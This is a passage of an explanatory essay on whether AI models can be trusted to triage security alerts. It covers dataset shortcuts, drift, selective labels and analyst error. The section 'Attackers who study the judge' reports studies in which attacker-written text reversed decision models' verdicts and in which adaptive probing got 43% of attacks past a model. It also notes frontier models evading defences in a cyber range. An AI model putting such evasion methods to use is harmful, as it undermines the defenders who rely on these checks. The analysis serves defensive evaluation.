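| Denial of service (flooding a device with traffic) | 593,576 | 99.9% |
| ARP spoofing | 61,042 | 35.7% |
| Network scanning | 51,155 | 99.9% |
| SQL injection (slipping commands to a database) | 33,814 | almost 100% |
| DNS beaconing (hidden contact with an attacker) | 1,611 | 0% |
| MQTT injection (forged messages between devices) | 486 | 88.6% |
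| Password guessing | 223 | 92.8% |

The model caught most of the password guessing after very few examples but missed most of the ARP spoofing even after tens of thousands. The difference lies mainly in the cues. Relayed traffic looks much like ordinary traffic in these measurements, and a single beacon looks like an ordinary web address lookup. Roy and Minu think a model could detect beaconing only from many connections over time. More examples of single connections would not help, because Re is close to zero for that task.

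The dataset's narrow coverage is a separate problem. The attack records come from 108 recording sessions, and apart from the ARP spoofing, 99.5% of them come from one machine. A model trained on them gets a huge amount of practice, but almost all of it is against a single attacker. We can't tell from this dataset how well the model would do against another attacker with different tools and habits. For training a security model, one example each of a thousand different attacks is probably more useful than a million records of the same attack.

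Even varied practice does not produce the same skill in every model. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on a mixture of old business emails, mailing-list messages and more recent phishing. On a mixed test, the F1 score of Google's Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.50 before this training to 0.91 after it. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B started higher, at 0.59, but reached only 0.66. Kahneman and Klein note that some people develop skilled intuitions faster than others, and the same seems to be true of models. A team therefore can't infer a model's skill from its training data alone.

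### How Bongard learned to judge

The open decision model Bongard is a useful case because its developers tried to give it the experience that intuition needs. *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) cites Kahneman and Klein on how expert intuition develops. The model accepts the same three types of question as Jev, and its developers trained it in three stages.

In the first stage, Bongard learned from 27 million judgments about text, tables, code and images. The answers came from human annotations, exact calculations and other models. Some examples came in pairs that differed in one detail, and the right answer changed only if that detail was relevant. These pairs should discourage shortcuts, since a model that responds to the wrong detail will get one of the two wrong.

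The model's answers still depended too much on how a question was asked. When Ding and colleagues restated questions, reordered the options or asked for the logical opposite, its answers agreed with its original ones only 79% of the time. So a trained model that always gives the same answer to identical input may still be inconsistent. It may judge the same login differently if an analyst asks whether it is "harmless" instead of "hostile".

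The second stage therefore trained the model to represent equivalent inputs in similar ways. Agreement rose to 89%, and accuracy on the restated questions rose from 75.7% to 85.9%. However, the model became more overconfident on outside data. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the new method, because the stage included further ordinary training.

In the third stage, Bongard was trained to predict the outcomes of actions in 29 simulated environments, including games, business simulations and computer tasks. From a given situation, the software tried every permitted action and recorded what followed, or calculated the result exactly. The scoring rule penalised Bongard least, on average, when it gave the true probability. Its accuracy on a fixed set of 16,992 questions from the simulations rose from 50.6% to 64.8%.

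The developers had better feedback than any SOC gets, because they could see what followed from every action, including the ones the model would have rejected. A team that closes an alert rarely finds out what an investigation would have shown. But Hogarth's definition of a kind environment also requires practice to resemble the real work, and network defence is not among the kinds of simulation that Ding and colleagues list. The questions used to measure the gain came from the same simulations as the practice. Scores on several other test sets improved too, but the developers acknowledge that they have not directly tested how well the model judges consequences in unfamiliar environments.

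Like a human professional, the finished model, Bongard, has fractionated expertise, meaning that it is skilled at some tasks in its field but not others. Ding and colleagues compared it with Jev on the same items. Bongard was clearly better at sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, with 93.1% correct against 79.8%. It identified phishing emails almost as well as Jev, with 87.8% against 90.2%. On prompt injection, where a text contains hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system, it scored only 56.9% against Jev's 75.9%. That test had just 116 items, so Bongard's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 66%. Even 66% would be a poor basis for letting an agent act on untrusted text.

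### Why not just measure the accuracy?

A practical person might object that if a model scores high enough on past alerts, the team doesn't need to know how it acquired its skill. Psychologists ask about an expert's environment and practice because they rarely have a good record of her accuracy. But a model can judge 10,000 old alerts overnight, and the team can count how many it got right.

If a team tests a model on a random sample of the team's own recent cases and knows the correct answers, the model's training history hardly matters. A model that does well on such a test is better than one that does badly, even if it has had much less practice. The test also reveals fractionated expertise if the team breaks down the results by type of attack.

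But the test measures accuracy on past cases, and the score carries over to future ones only if the environment stays regular enough for the same cues to keep their meaning. Roy and Minu's timestamps are an extreme example. The researchers tested the model on recording sessions it had never seen, and with timestamps it still caught 99.9% of attack traffic. Those sessions came from the same periods as the training sessions, so the dates were as informative as before, but they would be useless on any later date.

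The choice of test cases can also make a large difference. In another comparison, Roy and Minu left out timestamps and network addresses and tested the same kind of model. It caught 93.7% of attack traffic when they divided the records at random, so that records from one session could land in both the training data and the test, but 79.7% when they kept whole sessions apart. Both figures measure accuracy directly, but a buyer who saw only the first would expect the model to miss about 6% of attack traffic, when 20% is more realistic. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists this kind of leakage between training and test data, along with spurious correlations, among nine common pitfalls in research on language models for security.

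The test's labels must also be accurate. If the team counts every closed alert as harmless because nobody reopened it, a model that repeats the team's old mistakes will be marked correct. Bobe and colleagues found high rates of wrong labels even in public email collections that researchers use as benchmarks.

Direct measurement can replace an inquiry into the model's practice, but it is useful only if the environment is regular and the feedback is good.

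### Trust without transparency

Philosophers similarly debate whether anyone should believe the output of an algorithm that nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists may trust computer simulations that are reliable processes, a position they call computational reliabilism. They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the argument to machine learning. In his view, a person is justified in believing an output if it came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time.

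The opposing view is that justification requires transparency, so a person may believe an algorithm's output only if someone has shown her how the algorithm arrived at it and she has reason to accept the explanation. This would rule out acting on any unexplained verdict. It would also seem to rule out acting on the judgment of the neonatal nurses, who at first could not explain it.

Durán does not think that a good score is enough. He discusses a 2016 neural network that classified people as criminals or non-criminals from more than 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When the developers retrained it with random labels, its performance dropped to chance, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still holds that such a result does not justify believing that a person is a criminal. Developers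 can produce high accuracy through their choice of data and settings, and facial traits alone give no grounds for the conclusion. For him, reliability means a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a track record. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) specifies this range, requiring a system to be reliable for a particular task across the kinds of cases in which people use it.

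Transparency seems more useful than Durán allows. He uses the face classifier to argue that it doesn't help, because explaining the network's inner workings would only show how it got its high score. But he concedes in a note that an explanation might show that the network was ignoring everything scientifically relevant, which would be an excellent reason to distrust it. Security researchers have found shortcuts this way. Roy and Minu added and removed groups of features and compared the scores, while Perasso and colleagues measured how much the networks relied on different parts of a file. Neither method justifies a particular verdict, but both can show that a model's good record won't last.

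Reliabilism is still the better standard for a single verdict. The analyst with the closed login alert needs grounds for thinking that the agent's record will hold for logins like this one, but she does not need to know why it put the probability of an attack at 3%. A colleague who has checked which cues the agent depends on can give her better grounds for relying on its record than one who has only counted its successes.

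## How regular is the environment in which security judgments are made?

Security is a fairly irregular environment, but how irregular depends on the question. It may be easy to tell whether a server is behaving differently from last month, but impossible to tell from a password-reset request alone whether the account's owner sent it. An agent's good record on one of these questions is weak evidence of its reliability on the other.

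### What makes security irregular

Attackers change their behaviour to avoid detection, unlike the weather, whose cues keep their meaning because it doesn't respond to forecasts. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes how people who write malicious software often submit early versions of a program to public scanning services, see which detectors flag it, and revise the code until none do. So the cue a detector relies on most is the one an attacker has most reason to remove. In the lens model's terms, attackers deliberately lower Re, the best accuracy that the available cues allow.

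Some cues are harder for an attacker to remove than others. An attacker can easily change what a file looks like by compressing or encrypting it, but changing what the program does is harder, because a program that steals passwords has to access them.

Attacks and software also drift. Concept drift is a change over time in the statistical properties of the data a model judges. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) attributes drift in malware mainly to new functions, attempts to disguise the code and adaptation to different environments. Harmless activity drifts as well. For example, after a company moves its files to a cloud service, large uploads that would once have been alarming become routine. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) explains that abrupt drift is the easiest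 kind to detect and gradual drift is harder. A SOC may therefore fail to notice that an agent is getting slightly worse every week.

Finally, a lot of harmless activity is new or strange enough to look hostile. For example, some security products insert code into other programs to monitor them, a technique malware also uses. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) lists these insertions among the legitimate behaviours that set off detection rules.

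*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) tested Jev and other models as a first filter for web requests, with thresholds that let each model escalate about 5% of harmless traffic. Twenty-one sites had enough harmless traffic to compare. Jev escalated none of the harmless requests on 11 of them, but it escalated 88% on one site whose own software kept sending a stray pair of curly brackets.

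### Why anomaly detection struggled outside the laboratory

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators hardly used anomaly detectors, even though the detectors had done well in research papers. Operators instead relied almost entirely on software that matched traffic against descriptions of known attacks.

Sommer and Paxson's main answer was that machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector typically learns only from normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This works only if the examples cover everything normal. They rarely do, because even basic properties of network traffic, such as its volume and mix of applications, can vary widely over short periods without an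 attack.

They gave other reasons too. Errors do more harm in security than in, for example, recommending books. Researchers had little realistic public data, and the standard datasets were about a decade old. Another reason was what they called a semantic gap, where the detector reports a deviation but the operator still has to work out what it means.

Some of this has changed. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes GUIDE, a large set of real security incidents that Microsoft has released. The incidents come from about 6,100 organisations and were labelled by those organisations' own analysts. Models have changed more. A team can now ask a decision model directly whether a request is an attack, and the model can draw on what it has learned about attacks in general. Kisielewicz and colleagues compared this approach with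 anomaly detection on exploits (working attacks on particular software flaws) for 423 vulnerabilities from 2025 and 2026. The decision model, Jev, escalated 98% of them, while an older design of anomaly detector, which had learned only normal traffic, escalated 11%. A newer anomaly detector might have done better, but the gap is very large.

AI methods for screening security alerts are still rarely tested under real conditions. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 studies and found that only nine used real SOC data or a working deployment. Only one tested its method in more than one environment. Testing in several environments matters because models trained in one SOC consistently do worse in others, partly because they learn local facts. For example, if a company uses a certain machine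 to scan its own network, a model may learn that this machine is always harmless.

### "This is unusual" and "this is an attack"

People often merge the judgment that behaviour is unusual with the judgment that it is malicious. The first requires only a regular pattern of normal behaviour, while the second also requires a stable link between unusual behaviour and malice.

Suppose a payroll server has contacted the same six machines every night for two years, and tonight it contacts a seventh. A detector that calls this unusual deserves trust, because the normal pattern is very regular and anyone can confirm the verdict from the logs without knowing anything about attackers. But suppose the company's servers have produced 40 such surprises, of which 38 turned out to be new suppliers or replacement equipment and two, or 5%, were attacks. A detector that called all of them attacks would usually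 be wrong. The 5% rate may not last either, because it will fall if the company starts changing suppliers more often or if attackers learn to send stolen data through one of the six familiar machines.

A software developer's laptop contacts new addresses all day, so even a judgment that its activity is unusual is of little use. Industrial plants are at the other extreme. Ndichu and colleagues note that industrial control systems have deterministic baselines, so a departure from normal should be easy to recognise.

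A team with enough examples known to be harmless can measure the link between an oddity and malice. Saul and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to judge programs from records of what they did when run. Gemini called one harmless program malware, partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. Such changes are uncommon, but when Gemini turned its reasoning into a rule and the researchers ran the rule on 7,006 harmless programs, it matched 158 of them, or 2.3%.

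The researchers then applied the same check to 13,998 rules that Gemini had written from known malware. They dropped every rule that matched even one harmless program, along with some that failed technical checks, and kept 8,648. Gemini alone had wrongly flagged 8.8% of a sample of harmless programs. When the remaining rules decided the clear cases and Gemini decided only the rest, the false-positive rate on later programs was about 0.2%.

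Kisielewicz and colleagues separated oddity from malice in another way. They took 62 exploit requests and replaced the attack in each with something legitimate, such as an ordinary search term, but left the rest unchanged. The resulting "benign twins" were harmless but still had the odd shape of requests from an automated scanner. Jev escalated all 62 attacks and 37% of the twins. It scored every attack higher than its twin, so it could tell them apart. It still escalated some twins because the researchers had set the threshold on ordinary browsing traffic, where few requests have this odd shape.

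ModernBERT, a small language model trained on attacks that included older exploits, did much worse. It caught 99% of the recent exploits but also escalated 89% of the twins. It had apparently learned the shortcut of escalating requests that looked like a scanner's.

The link fails in the other direction too, since an attack may look entirely ordinary. In an authentication bypass, an attacker gets around a login check, sometimes with a request that would be legitimate from somebody else. Whether the request is legitimate depends on the application's state, which the request doesn't reveal. With thresholds meant to close no more than about 5% of attacks, Jev closed 23% of the 35 recent authentication bypasses. Clef, a decision model from the internet company Cloudflare, closed 47%.

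### Training on the past and testing on the future

Researchers can measure how long cues stay predictive by training a model on old cases and testing it on later ones. The usual practice, however, was to shuffle cases from all periods together and test on a random part of them, so the model trained partly on cases that came after the ones it was tested on.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed how much shuffling old and new apps together had inflated the scores of detectors of malicious Android apps. It used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to test two well-known detectors. When the apps were shuffled, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so shuffling puts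 relatives of nearly every test program into the training data.

The size of such a drop is only a rough measure of irregularity, because it also depends on which cues the detector uses. Saul and colleagues found this with Windows programs. They trained detectors on programs from September 2019 and earlier and tested them on each of the following twelve months. A conventional model that looked only at the files themselves fell from an F1 of 0.975 to 0.91 over the year. Their own system, Trident, combines that kind of model with the behavioural rules and Gemini's reading of each program's behaviour, and it scored 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year. Both were tested on the same malware, so its behaviour seems to have been a more stable cue than its appearance.

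However, Gemini 3 came out years after these programs and may have learned about some of them in training. If so, the language model brought knowledge of the future into the test, even though the researchers kept their own data in chronological order. Any time-ordered test that combines a recent model with old attacks will have this problem.

Retraining helps with drift, but people have to keep labelling new samples. Monthly updates raised the conventional model's average F1 from 0.966 to 0.978, slightly below Trident's 0.982. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' work, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

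Another way to simulate new kinds of attack is to leave one type out of the training data. Kisielewicz and colleagues did this with path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a server into returning files from outside the permitted folder. ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of these attacks when it had trained on other path traversal attacks, and 55% of the same attacks when it had not. It was often confident in its mistakes. Over ten training runs, it gave between 37% and 60% of the unfamiliar attacks a probability below 5%. A team that automatically closed everything below 5% would have missed about half of these attacks.

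Jev and Clef, which the researchers had not trained for the task, escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks of each type. That is a much better result, but these attacks are old and public, so both models' training data may have included them. Attacks that became public after a model's release are a fairer test. Jev escalated all nine of these, and Clef, which came out later, escalated four of five. With only nine cases, Jev's true rate could be as low as 66%, and all nine attacks were of known types.

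Still, some cues will carry over when a new attack resembles older ones. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, became public in December 2021. Kisielewicz and colleagues replayed Log4Shell attacks against the June 2021 version of a popular set of filtering rules. The set had no rule written for Log4Shell, but an existing general rule blocked every attack that arrived in one part of a web request. When the same attacks arrived in a part that the rule didn't check, the rule set blocked 2% of them.

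### Expert agreement and identical records

If two experts see the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong, so frequent disagreement suggests weak cues or unskilled experts. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that security engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) agreed on 94.2% of verdicts about simulated cloud incidents. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.87. This is high, but the second engineer was reviewing the first one's label, and the researchers had designed the cases to have a definite answer.

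Agreement was lower when two experts from a SOC separately marked which events in a sequence deserved attention. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025) reports that their answers were identical in about 40% of cases and very different in about 20%. Experts may therefore agree that something is an attack but disagree about which events show it.

High agreement can also reflect a shared habit. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, studied the labels in GUIDE, which sort incidents into true attacks, harmless events that the alert described correctly, and false alarms. Within one organisation, they could predict the label with 91.1% accuracy by looking up how that organisation had labelled earlier alerts from the same detector. Across organisations, they found no information that predicted the label better than always guessing the most common one. Several large organisations had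 given all their incidents the same label.

Liu and Wang conclude that the labels reflect each organisation's policy. A triage agent trained on these labels would be learning in a very regular environment and could score about 91%, but much of what it learned would be how a particular organisation closes its tickets.

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that some error is unavoidable for any model if and only if the same input can occur with different labels. Suppose 100 logins are identical in every recorded field and 10 of them are attacks. The most accurate policy is to dismiss all 100, which misses all 10 attacks. No amount of training on those fields would separate the attacks from the legitimate logins, but calling each employee might.

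*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) counts identical records with conflicting labels in 46.8 million records of laboratory traffic from internet-connected devices. About 1.9 million distinct records occurred more than once. Of these, 905, or about one in 2,000, were labelled harmless in some instances and an attack in others, while 451,969, nearly a quarter, had labels from more than one family of attack. For repeated records, the measurements were therefore almost always enough to distinguish attacks from harmless traffic, but often not enough to identify the kind of attack.

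The number of collisions can overstate or understate how many cases nobody could judge correctly. Some collisions may be labelling errors, since dataset creators often label traffic by the time of the attack and the addresses involved, a method that *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) warns produces mistakes. But a detailed record of a login or an email may never repeat exactly, so a real dataset could have no collisions and still contain many such cases.

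### Uneven skill across types of incident

SIR-Bench shows fractionated expertise in a working agent. Begimher and colleagues at AWS built the benchmark and used it to test AWS's own investigation agent. They replayed 129 patterns from real incident records, with variations, in controlled cloud accounts to produce 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were false alarms. The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms.

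| Type of incident | Attacks detected | False alarms rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration (e.g. storage left open to the public) | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% |
| Brute force (repeated password guessing) | 99.3% | 61.0% |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% |
| All cases | 97.1% | 73.4% |

The last column contains an error somewhere. The four rejection rates average about 69% when weighted by the number of cases, which doesn't match the overall rate of 73.4%. The detection rates do match their overall figure.

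Even so, the differences between types are large. The agent was nearly perfect at detecting brute-force attacks but wrongly raised the alarm on 39% of the harmless cases. Repeated failed logins clearly show that something is happening, but the cause can be a forgotten script with an expired password. With malicious files, the agent wrongly raised the alarm on more than half of the harmless cases. It could see only a log of actions on the cloud account, which doesn't record the programs running inside a machine. A more skilful agent would face the same limit if it had only that log. Begimher and colleagues plan to add logs from the machines themselves, which should help more than improving the agent would, because it raises Re.

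They also compare the agent with experienced human analysts, who they say typically detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. They attribute these ranges to "SOC operational data" but cite no source, and the analysts did not judge the same 794 cases. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that the agent detects attacks better than a person does.

### Attackers who study the judge

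A model that judges emails or web requests reads text that an attacker may have written. Some of that text may be meant to influence the model rather than the human victim. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) measured how often such text reversed correct verdicts by 14 decision models. The rate ranged from 0% to below 5% for five models and from about 17% to 49% for the other nine, including Jev at 23%.

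All 14 models had the same kind of interface and answered the same questions, so a buyer can't infer a model's resistance from the type of product. The tasks involved comparing written answers on general topics, and the rates may be different in security work. In Kisielewicz and colleagues' tests on web attacks, simple manipulations hardly reduced the share that Jev escalated. But when the researchers kept adjusting attacks in response to Jev's scores, they got 43% of the attacks past Jev within 300 attempts. When asked again about the requests that had got through, Jev escalated them in 60% of its answers.

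Attackers will probably find it easier to be patient now that AI systems can do some of the attacking. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that frontier models exploited real web vulnerabilities, moved through simulated company networks and altered their attacks to get past defences. The models also found vulnerabilities that the benchmark's designers had not listed, which is original security research.

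AI probably makes security less regular. Attackers have tended to reuse tools and methods because new ones took skilled people a long time to develop, and that reuse is a large part of why last year's attacks help predict this year's. If AI systems make new methods quick to develop, cues tied to a particular tool could stop being useful much sooner, and a good score on old attacks would be a weaker reason to trust an agent. Cues tied to what attackers want should last longer, because an intruder who finds a new way into the payroll server still has to get the data out.

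## What feedback does a security model get on its mistakes?

A security model gets fast and fairly complete feedback on its false alarms but very little on the attacks it misses, because investigators determine whether the alerts it escalates are real attacks and rarely look at the ones it dismisses.

### Labels for escalated alerts only

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. Their example in *The Selective Labels Problem* is bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him, so its records can't show what the jailed defendants would have done. Medical researchers have long called a version of this problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they select for a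 definitive test.

In alert triage, a team learns whether an alert was a real attack mainly by escalating it. Suppose 100 attacks set off alerts in a year, and the agent escalates 60 of them and dismisses 40. Investigators confirm the 60, and two of the other 40 come to light later, perhaps because a customer finds her data for sale. The team now knows of 62 attacks, so it records the agent's recall as 60/62, or 97%, when the true figure is 60%.

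Recorded recall also falls only slightly when the agent gets much worse. If r is true recall and d is the share of dismissed attacks that later come to light, recorded recall is r / (r + d(1 − r)). In the example, d is 2/40, or 5%. At that rate, an agent with a true recall of 90% has a recorded recall of 99%, and one with a true recall of 30% still has a recorded recall of 90%. A manager who saw recorded recall drop from 99% to 90% would be unlikely to guess that the agent had gone from missing one attack in ten to missing seven in ten.

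A SOC may fill gaps in its data with guesses, whereas a court at least knows that it has no data on the defendants it jailed. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes how Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, immediately labels an alert "benign" if its analysts don't put it into an investigation. Under that rule, 38 of the 100 attacks above would enter the training data as harmless alerts. The agent would be helping to produce the evidence that it was right, and it would learn to dismiss more attacks like them.

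Leaving the label blank avoids that error but causes a subtler one. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes learns P(Y=1|X, D=1), the probability of an attack among alerts with recorded features X that a person decided to escalate. The team needs P(Y=1|X), the probability among all alerts with those features. Suppose analysts escalate a foreign login only after the employee's manager has said that the employee isn't travelling, and half of these escalated logins turn out to be attacks. A model trained without the manager's answer will give every foreign login a 50% probability of being an attack, even if the true figure for all foreign logins is 2%.

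### What a team can still measure

Selective labels are less of a problem when comparing two judges. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. He could check whether the borrower repaid when a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, but he had no repayment record to check when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved.

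The same reasoning applies to an agent that a SOC tests on old alerts. If the analysts escalated an alert that the agent would have dismissed, the investigation shows who was right. If both dismissed it, they were both right or both wrong, so it doesn't affect the comparison. That leaves the alerts that the analysts dismissed and the agent would have escalated. If there are 30 of these among 10,000, the team can investigate them all. It will then know whether the analysts or the agent judged better, but not how many attacks both missed.

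D'Amour also explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about live trials. A SOC could randomly divide new alerts between analysts who see the agent's advice and analysts who don't, so both groups should receive about the same number of attacks. If the first group confirms 360 attacks and the second confirms 300, the advice increased the number caught by a fifth. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many attacks either group missed. It does assume that a decision on one alert doesn't affect another, which is doubtful in security because one intrusion can set off a dozen alerts. It would be safer to randomise whole customers or networks. A single SOC might also need years to see that many attacks.

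### Six sources of feedback

The table lists several ways a SOC can learn the truth about an alert. A source is independent if it would give the same label whatever the model's verdict.

| Source | Speed | Completeness | Accuracy | Independence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' dispositions (the outcomes they record) | Minutes | Poor for dismissed alerts | Fair | Poor if analysts see the verdict first |
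| Reports from users and customers | Minutes to months | Poor, limited to what people notice | Good on simple facts, such as who logged in | Good |
| Incident investigations | Weeks to months | Poor, limited to breaches somebody discovered | Very good | Fair, since many start from an escalated alert |
| Replayed attack data | Immediate | Good for the recorded attacks only | Good | Good, unless the model trained on the same attacks |
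| Red-team exercises | Days | Good for the team's own attacks only | Very good | Good |
| Simulated environments | Immediate | Complete within the simulation | Very good within the simulation | Good |

The feedback sources with complete answers all use artificial or recorded attacks. For example, an organisation can hire a red team to attack it. The team's members know what they did and when, so the SOC can find every alert they set off and count how many the agent dismissed. This gives a true recall figure, but only for the few methods the team used.

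Replayed data covers more attacks and costs less. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) presents ALERT-BENCH, which loads recorded activity from known attacks into a working log system. The agent starts from one alert and must search the logs for evidence, as an analyst would, before deciding whether to escalate.

Artificial data can be too easy to classify. Turcotte and colleagues' triage model, AACT, had an F1 score of 0.95 on alerts from eight simulated networks, but 0.78 on Sophos's real alerts. A simple baseline that used only how often alerts of the same type had been malicious did almost as well as AACT on the simulated alerts, scoring 0.92. Some of the simulated data's labels also needed correction because they marked events as malicious outside the periods when the simulated attacks took place.

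### Models that imitate analysts

Sophos built AACT to predict whether its own analysts would investigate an alert. The model relies mainly on their recent decisions, such as the share of similar alerts they investigated over the past day, week and month. If the predicted chance is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert. In six months of live use, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36%.

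Sophos measured the 1.36% false negative rate by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed, which is more than many teams do. But it counted a false negative only when an analyst would have investigated the alert. If AACT and the analyst would both dismiss an attack, it counts as a success. The rate therefore measures disagreement with analysts and could be well below the true miss rate.

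AACT also inherits the analysts' errors. Turcotte and colleagues report that it missed two security incidents entirely, both because analysts had mislabelled alerts. Such an error can quickly affect how AACT handles later alerts. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert about a stolen account, her decision lowers the account's investigation rate within about five minutes. The next alert about that account may then get a lower score, and AACT may close it before anyone sees it.

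Turcotte and colleagues say that customers report most mislabelled alerts and that Sophos corrects them before it retrains the model. But the share that customers report seems impossible to know, because Sophos can count only the wrong labels that somebody has found.

Other triage systems learn from similar labels. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) uses several thousand real investigations and treats the analyst's final decision as the correct answer. Its "non-actionable" class includes alerts that the analyst left undetermined for lack of evidence. A model trained only to separate actionable from non-actionable alerts would learn to treat these undetermined alerts like those the analyst had checked and found harmless.

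### How often analysts are wrong

The best recent evidence on analysts' errors comes from *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). In the study, 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC had half an hour to review six cases from the SOC's own records, using their usual tools. They had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why.

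They got 60 of the 72 verdicts right, or 83%. On the two cases that were real threats, they were right 19 times out of 24. Only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts came with a correct explanation, so human labels are often unexplained verdicts too. Moosmann and colleagues found that neither experience nor confidence was a good predictor of who could explain a verdict. This is a reason for caution about Turcotte and colleagues' proposal to give more weight to labels from experienced analysts.

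Twelve people and six cases are too few to establish an error rate for the profession, and the limit of five minutes per case may have hurt their performance. That limit is not unusually short, though. At Sophos, 90% of triage times fall between one and 16 minutes.

Even the researchers' labels are open to question. They classify one case, a large volume of Windows connectivity checks, as a trivial false positive, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' score falls to 54 out of 72, or 75%.

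### What counts as a false positive?

Some disagreements over labels arise because people use the same term differently. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs for *99% False Positives*, and one said that 99% of the alarms in their SOC were false positives. Wei and colleagues cite this as an empirical rate, but it was one person's estimate. Alahmadi and colleagues found that it mostly referred to "benign triggers", where the detector correctly recognises something that the organisation has a legitimate reason to do or has chosen to tolerate. For example, an alarm about out-of-date Java software is accurate, but many companies have old Java versions that they don't intend to replace.

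One customer got alarms that really were false. It sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use. A better detector would stop these alarms but not the ones about outdated Java. If both kinds get the label "false positive", a model may learn to ignore outdated Java even at a company that would want to know about it.

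Incentives also affect how analysts label alerts. An interviewee said that analysts who monitor other companies' networks tend to report too much to customers to be safe. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which encourages them to dismiss alerts. A model trained on labels from both kinds of SOC would learn from both excessive reports and mistaken dismissals.

### Corrections that mostly go one way

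People fix false alarms because they are annoyed by them every day, but a missed attack bothers nobody until it is discovered. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) measured the result in Sigma, a large public collection of detection rules. When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, such as "don't alert if this backup program did it". Over nine years they added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years after they were added.

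Exclusions lasted about as long even when the rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique, where a mistake would matter more. Many exclusions are probably still correct, and the study doesn't count the attacks they have hidden. But 64% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name would apply to any program whose author chose the right filename, which requires no special privileges. The rules are public, so an attacker can look up the name.

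These are handwritten rules, but a team that retrains a model whenever analysts complain about false alarms gives it the same one-sided feedback. The model will raise fewer alerts, and the team's records will show this as an improvement.

### Labels given after seeing the verdict

Sophos trains AACT without the alerts that AACT itself closed, so that the model doesn't learn from its own verdicts. In one six-month dataset, this meant discarding 728,834 of about 1.2 million alerts. The precaution is sensible, but AACT can still influence its own training through the analysts, who see its score from 0 to 10 beside an alert, along with the main features behind it. An analyst who sees 9.2 may open an investigation partly because of the score, and her decision is then used to train the model as if it were independent confirmation.

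Low scores are more dangerous. Suppose an analyst rechecks a batch of dismissed alerts that contains ten attacks, and would recognise eight of them if she didn't know the agent's verdicts. If she knows the verdicts and accepts half of them without checking, she will find about four. The team will conclude that the agent missed four attacks, and the other six will go into the training data as harmless, as if the analyst had independently confirmed the agent's verdicts. The team could avoid about four of these six errors by hiding the agent's verdicts until the analyst has recorded her own.

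### Months of delay

Breaches reveal missed attacks, but slowly. In the cases behind Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an article on IBM's annual study, puts the average much higher, at 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. IBM surveyed 602 organisations with incidents between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

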